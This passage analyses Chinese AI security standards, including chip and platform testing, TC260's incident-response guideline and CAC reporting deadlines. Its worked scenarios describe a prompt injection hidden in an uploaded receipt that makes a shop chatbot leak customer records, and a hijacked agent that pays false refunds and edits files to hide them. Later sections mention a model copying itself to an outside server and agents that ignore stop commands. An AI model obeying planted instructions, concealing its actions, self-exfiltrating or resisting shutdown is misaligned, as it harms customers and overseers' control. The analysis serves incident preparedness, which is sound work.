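The American government also links platform security to competition between countries. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop in July 2026 on standards for secure AI data centres. Its announcement cites a national plan that calls for such standards and aims to maintain American dominance in AI.

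### Whether a platform can pass or fail

An assessor can use a framework standard to check whether a platform has a certain function, but not necessarily whether the function is good enough. For example, to check that a platform keeps customers separate, a tester could put a harmless phrase in an accelerator's memory, end the job, and look for the phrase from another customer's account. To reach the same verdict, two laboratories would need to agree on how often to repeat the test, which chips to include and which attack methods to try. A five-page framework is unlikely to specify all this.

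The ordinary parts of a platform are easier to assess. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to join a graded protection scheme, and assessors already check logins, logs and similar controls against the baseline that GB/T 45958 cites. Most of the missing tests are for the parts specific to AI.

An industry association has written some of them. The Cyber Security Association of China's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025) took effect on 28 May 2026 and lists GB/T 45958 as a reference. CESI and Huawei were among the drafters, along with the chip makers Enflame and Cambricon. Each of its 19 requirements has test steps and an expected result. For example:

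- The tester cuts the power during a firmware update. (Firmware is the basic software built into a chip.) The chip must restore its firmware and start normally.
- The tester tries to install an older version of the firmware, and the chip must refuse it.
- The tester measures the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation at least 100,000 times while it uses a secret key. The measurements should not reveal the key.

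Only 11 of the requirements count towards conformity. The test for leaking keys is recommended but not required, as are encrypting models with a hardware-protected key and confidential computing on the accelerator. A chip can therefore conform to the standard without any special protection for the weights it is processing. These optional items would do the most to protect weights on shared machines, but the drafters may have made them optional because many current chips would fail.

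The Global Computing Consortium's *Technical requirements and evaluation methods for confidential computing platform* (2025), another association standard, sets out requirements and test methods for confidential computing. A buyer could ask for conformity with both association standards, but neither provides tests for a whole platform, including its scheduler.

TC260 doesn't seem to have announced a national test standard for platforms, although its January 2025 plan has a group for testing and evaluation. The ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, is drafting security requirements for AI cloud platforms, according to its *1st Revised baseline text for X.sr-AIcp* (2026). ETSI's new requirements are "concrete and actionable", says Scott Cadzow, chair of the responsible committee, in Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. ETSI took 39 months to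 move from a framework to these requirements. If TC260 took as long after issuing GB/T 45958, it would publish its own requirements in late 2028.

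## Classifying and responding to AI security incidents

The chatbot rules mostly apply before a service launches, so they give little help to a company whose model starts leaking customers' addresses after launch. On 22 September 2025, TC260 released a practice guideline on emergency response for generative AI services. The guideline is voluntary, but earlier that month the CAC had issued binding rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents that also cover AI services.

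### Classes and grades

The guideline is for companies that provide generative AI services and for the departments that handle their incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). Like chatbot registration, it supports the 2023 Interim Measures. It doesn't cover a bank's credit-scoring model, because such a model generates no content.

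MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten classes of incident, while Concordia AI describes three. The explanation is probably that TC260 took its classes from GB/T 20986-2023, China's general standard for cybersecurity incidents. That standard has ten classes, and three of them cover most of what goes wrong with a chatbot:

- Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output.
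- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with the model and flooding the service with requests until it fails.

The general standard's other classes include equipment failures, improper operations and abnormal behaviour.

LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains that one event can belong to several classes because TC260 considered causes and attack methods as well as harms. If someone poisons a model's data so that the model defames a local official, the company has both a data incident and a content incident. It still has to decide which is the main incident, because the guideline expects a separate plan for each class.

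AI security incidents fall into four grades, with Level 1 the most severe. In the risk levels for AI applications, by contrast, a higher number means greater risk. An incident's grade depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss, and the harm to society. Concordia AI gives large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2.

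Companies can find more precise thresholds in the grading guide attached to the CAC's reporting rules. The CAC based it on the same general standard, so the two sets of grades should largely match. Its typical figures include:

| Grade | People whose personal information leaks | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, especially major | 100 million or more | 100 million yuan or more |
| Level 2, major | 10 million or more | 20 million yuan or more |
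| Level 3, significant | 1 million or more | 5 million yuan or more |
| Level 4, general | Fewer | Less |

An incident can also reach a higher grade for other reasons, such as a long failure of an important system.

### Preparation, monitoring, response and review

The guideline divides incident response into four stages. During preparation, a company writes a plan for each class and grade of incident, sets up and trains a response team, and holds drills. It also builds keyword lists and a library of known risks. During monitoring, it watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the system's traffic, with automatic alerts.

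The response stage starts with grading the incident and activating the right plan. The team then investigates, contains the problem, restores the service and tests it. Afterwards the company reviews what happened and updates its plans and training. China's Emergency Response Law, which covers disasters and epidemics, also has four phases but treats recovery as a separate phase, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025).

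Much of this would suit any online service. The more specific advice concerns the model, but some of it won't help in the first hours. Concordia AI lists suspending the service and retraining the model as ways to contain an incident. A company can suspend a service in minutes, but retraining may take days or weeks, so retraining is part of the repair rather than containment.

Unlike most computer failures, content incidents also require the provider to correct information that people have already read, since fixing the model doesn't help them. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes a case in the December 2024 draft in which a system gave misleading medical information, and the provider had to stop the information from spreading and correct it.

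### Who has to report, and how quickly

Under the guideline, companies report incidents of Level 3 and above immediately and less serious ones through routine channels. The CAC's rules turn "immediately" into hours. They took effect on 1 November 2025, and PwC's *China’s cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) ranks them among the strictest in the world. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation, gives these deadlines for incidents of Level 3 and above:

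| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Any operator, if the incident affects critical information infrastructure | The responsible cybersecurity authority and the police | 1 hour |
| Central government agencies' subordinate bodies | The agency's own cyberspace affairs office | 2 hours |
| Other network operators | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

Most AI companies are in the last row. "Network operator" includes anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so a shop with a chatbot on its website counts. The operator must grade an incident as soon as it learns of it. The provincial office then has an hour to report serious cases to the CAC.

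Because four hours is rarely enough to find out what happened, a company may first send a short report with its name, the systems involved, the time and type of incident, the damage so far and the steps it has taken. It has 24 hours to add the rest, including the likely cause and any clues about the attacker. A full analysis is due within 30 days after the incident ends. If the company suspects a crime, it must tell the police immediately.

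Companies face heavier penalties if their late or false reports lead to serious harm. A company that took proper precautions, reported on time and limited the damage may get a reduced penalty or none, which gives it a reason to report an incident it could perhaps have hidden.

Companies may also have to satisfy their industry regulator. For example, MIIT's trial emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and telecoms (*工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*) uses the same four grades.

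Reporting deadlines abroad are longer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 allows 72 hours to report safety incidents. The comparison is rough because these rules apply to developers of the most advanced models, while China's cover almost every organisation with a network.

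### A customer-service model leaks personal records

Suppose an online furniture shop has a chatbot that can look up orders. Customers can upload a receipt when they complain about a delivery. An attacker uploads one with hidden text that tells the model to list 50 other customers' orders, then uses a script to repeat the attack all weekend. At 9:00 on Monday, an employee notices a reply full of phone numbers. The shop will eventually learn from its logs that the attacker obtained the names, phone numbers and addresses of 1.2 million people.

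All three main classes could apply, because the hidden instruction is an attack, the replies violate people's privacy, and personal data has leaked. "Data incident" is the most useful choice, because the urgent tasks are to stop the leak and find out whose records were exposed.

The incident is Level 3 because it affects 1.2 million people, but at 9:00 the shop knows about only 50 of them. If it waits for an exact count, it may miss the four-hour deadline. It is safer to start from the worst case. If the chatbot's account could read the orders of three million customers, the shop should assume Level 3 until the logs show otherwise. If that assumption turns out to be wrong, the shop will have filed one unnecessary report.

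The grade would be harder to decide if the records included bank account numbers, which Chinese law treats as sensitive. A leak of 1.2 million is far below the usual Level 2 threshold of ten million, but TC260's example of a Level 2 incident is a mass leak of sensitive data. The shop would be wise to report the higher grade, since the deadline is the same either way.

The shop's actions, in order, would be roughly these:

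| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| At once | Cut the chatbot's access to the order database; save the logs and the uploaded receipts |
| At once | Call in the response team, grade the incident and tell the police about the suspected theft |
| Monday, 13:00 | Send the first report to the provincial cyberspace office |
| As soon as the shop can identify them | Warn the affected customers about fraudulent calls |
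| Tuesday morning | Send the cause, the likely further harm and clues about the attacker |
| Before the chatbot gets its access back | Repair the flaw, then repeat the attack to check the repair |
| 30 days after the incident is over | Send the full analysis |

The chatbot can keep answering questions about sofa sizes throughout, as long as it can't reach the database. The receipts need saving because someone cleaning up in a hurry may delete the malicious files, which are the best evidence.

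If only 40,000 people's records had leaked, the incident would normally be Level 4 and the four-hour deadline wouldn't apply. But the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to limit the damage immediately and notify the authorities after a leak of any size. The company usually has to notify the people affected too.

Better monitoring could have ended the attack on Saturday. At 50 records per reply, the attacker needed 24,000 replies, or about one every seven seconds for 48 hours, which is more often than any real customer complains. A filter that checks each reply separately for prohibited content could miss this, but a simple limit on how many records the chatbot retrieves per hour would catch it.

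The Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau found the same weakness when it inspected registered AI models and services in 2026. It concluded that most operators still concentrate on reducing wrong output and cannot show an inspector that they control where output and data go. The bureau wants companies to record where data came from and what they used it for, records the furniture shop would need to count the victims.

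A supplier may notice an attack before the operator does. The reporting rules require operators to use their contracts to oblige security and maintenance companies to tell them about incidents and help with the reports. If the shop rents its chatbot from a software company that saw the odd traffic on Saturday, such a clause could save the shop two days.

### When an agent has made payments or altered files

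Now suppose the shop replaces the chatbot with an agent that can pay refunds and edit order files. The same kind of hidden instruction makes it pay 900,000 yuan in false refunds within ten minutes and alter 150 files to hide the refunds.

The altered files are a data incident. The payments are harder to classify, since no data leaked and the payment system worked as designed. They fit "cyberattack" because there was an attacker. If the agent had misread the refund policy instead, the closest class would be "improper operations", which covers mistakes and misuse of permissions. That class suits errors by a careless employee, and it seems reasonable to use it for an agent's errors too.

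A mistaken refund less clearly counts as an incident under the reporting rules. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the cause can be a software defect as well as an attack, but the event must harm a network or system, or the data and business applications in it. Deleting an archive clearly harms data, but a mistaken refund qualifies only if "harm to a business application" includes cases where the application runs normally but takes the wrong action.

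The grades fit this incident worse than the classes do. A loss of 900,000 yuan is Level 4, so the shop doesn't have to report it within four hours. But the agent was losing 90,000 yuan a minute and would have reached Level 3 in about 56 minutes. It stayed at Level 4 only because somebody happened to be watching. Grading incidents by the harm done makes sense for deciding how urgently to inform the government, but it is a poor way to decide whether the agent is safe to restart.

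Grading each company's loss separately can also hide a large problem. If 200 shops use the same agent and each loses 100,000 yuan, the total is 20 million yuan, which would be enough for Level 2 at a single company. Instead there are 200 Level 4 incidents, and the four-hour rule applies to none of them. Probably only the agent's supplier can see the pattern, so a rule on adding up linked incidents would be most useful if it applied to suppliers.

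The four stages still work for an agent, but the response stage needs more detail:

1. **Stop the agent**, along with any scheduled tasks and any other agents it has started.
2. **Revoke its access** at the bank and on the file server, which works even if the agent keeps running.
3. **Save the logs and the agent's memory**, then clear any planted instruction from the memory before restarting the agent.
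4. **Reverse the actions**, starting with the payments, since a bank has less chance of recalling money once the thief has moved it on.

Different people should do the first two steps at the same time. Reversal has no real equivalent for a chatbot, and it can do damage of its own. If the agent made 4,000 edits that day and 150 were false, restoring last night's backup would also erase 3,850 correct ones. With a log of every change, the shop can undo just the false edits. Some actions, such as sending an email to a stranger, can't be undone, and the shop can only warn whoever they might hurt.

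China's advice on OpenClaw is closer to these needs. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association, recommended monitoring abnormal behaviour in real time. Zhang and colleagues report that it also told organisations to shut down, handle, trace and rectify any risk as soon as they found it. This advice covers stopping the agent and keeping records, but it is vague about reversing what the agent did.

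### Later work on incidents

As of December 2026, TC260 doesn't appear to have adapted the guideline for agents or started turning it into a national standard. It has instead put incident response into broader documents, such as the January 2026 draft on AI applications, which provides for human takeover and emergency shutdown.

Framework 3.0 has the most ambitious wording. Its fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (应急响应体系, "emergency response system") so that AI always remains under human control. Much of this comes from Xi Jinping, who asked for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" at a Politburo meeting in April 2025. TC260 placed the phrase next to a warning about agents that behave uncontrollably, a subject its 2025 guideline does not cover.

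The Framework also describes an incident that would be hard to handle under the guideline. An agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack another system, and in severe cases this could cause widespread incidents without any of the warning signs that the guideline's monitoring stage depends on. The agent's owner might also learn of the attack only from the victim, who would have no plan for dealing with someone else's agent.

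Sharing information between companies would help with such cases. CCTV News quoted Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, who suggested that industry bodies pass incident notices on to AI users and security companies. If they did, the other 199 shops could block the false receipts once the first shop noticed them. However, companies may hesitate to share news that embarrasses them.

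### Preparing for the most severe incidents

Concordia AI's main criticism is that the guideline leaves out loss of control and most kinds of dangerous misuse. The omission is odd because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the government's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security together with earthquakes and infectious diseases.

The guideline grades incidents by harm that has already happened, so adding the missing risks to its list of examples would not fix it. Suppose a model under test copies itself to an outside server, and staff find and delete the copy within an hour. Nobody has lost money, no customer's data has leaked and the public has noticed nothing. This could be the most important event at the company all year, but by the three criteria it is Level 4 at most, and it may not count at all because the model wasn't yet part of a service.

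TC260 could solve this by grading some incidents on the harm they could have caused. A California law in force since January 2026 provides a precedent. It requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, even if no one has been hurt yet.

For other severe risks, any response would come too late. A company can suspend a model that has explained how to make a nerve agent, but it can't take back the answer. Zhang and colleagues compare this to fire safety and say they care more about fire-resistant buildings than fire escapes. They want developers to commit to "frontier safety policies". Each developer would name the dangerous abilities its models might acquire, test for them regularly, and decide in advance which safeguards each ability would trigger. Regulators could make such a policy a condition of registration. These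 policies would strengthen what the guideline calls preparation and monitoring.

The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It works only for dangers that someone has foreseen and can measure, and it depends on companies keeping their word. Three Chinese companies promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but none had done so by the end of 2025, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. These cases are a good argument for putting such policies into law, though a legal duty wouldn't improve the tests.

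Concordia AI also sees value in the current guideline, because companies that follow it will develop procedures and contacts they could use in a worse emergency. This seems right for loss of control. A team that has practised cutting off a misbehaving refund agent at night, and knows whom to call at the provincial office, has learned much of what it would need for a more capable system. The argument is much less convincing for weapons, where the damage may happen far from the company and months after the conversation with the AI.

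The drills would be more useful if they included an agent that doesn't stop when told to. The guideline already recommends regular exercises, so a company can add this one without waiting for TC260. The company could give a test agent a harmless task, disable the normal stop button, and time how long staff take to cut off the agent's access by other means.
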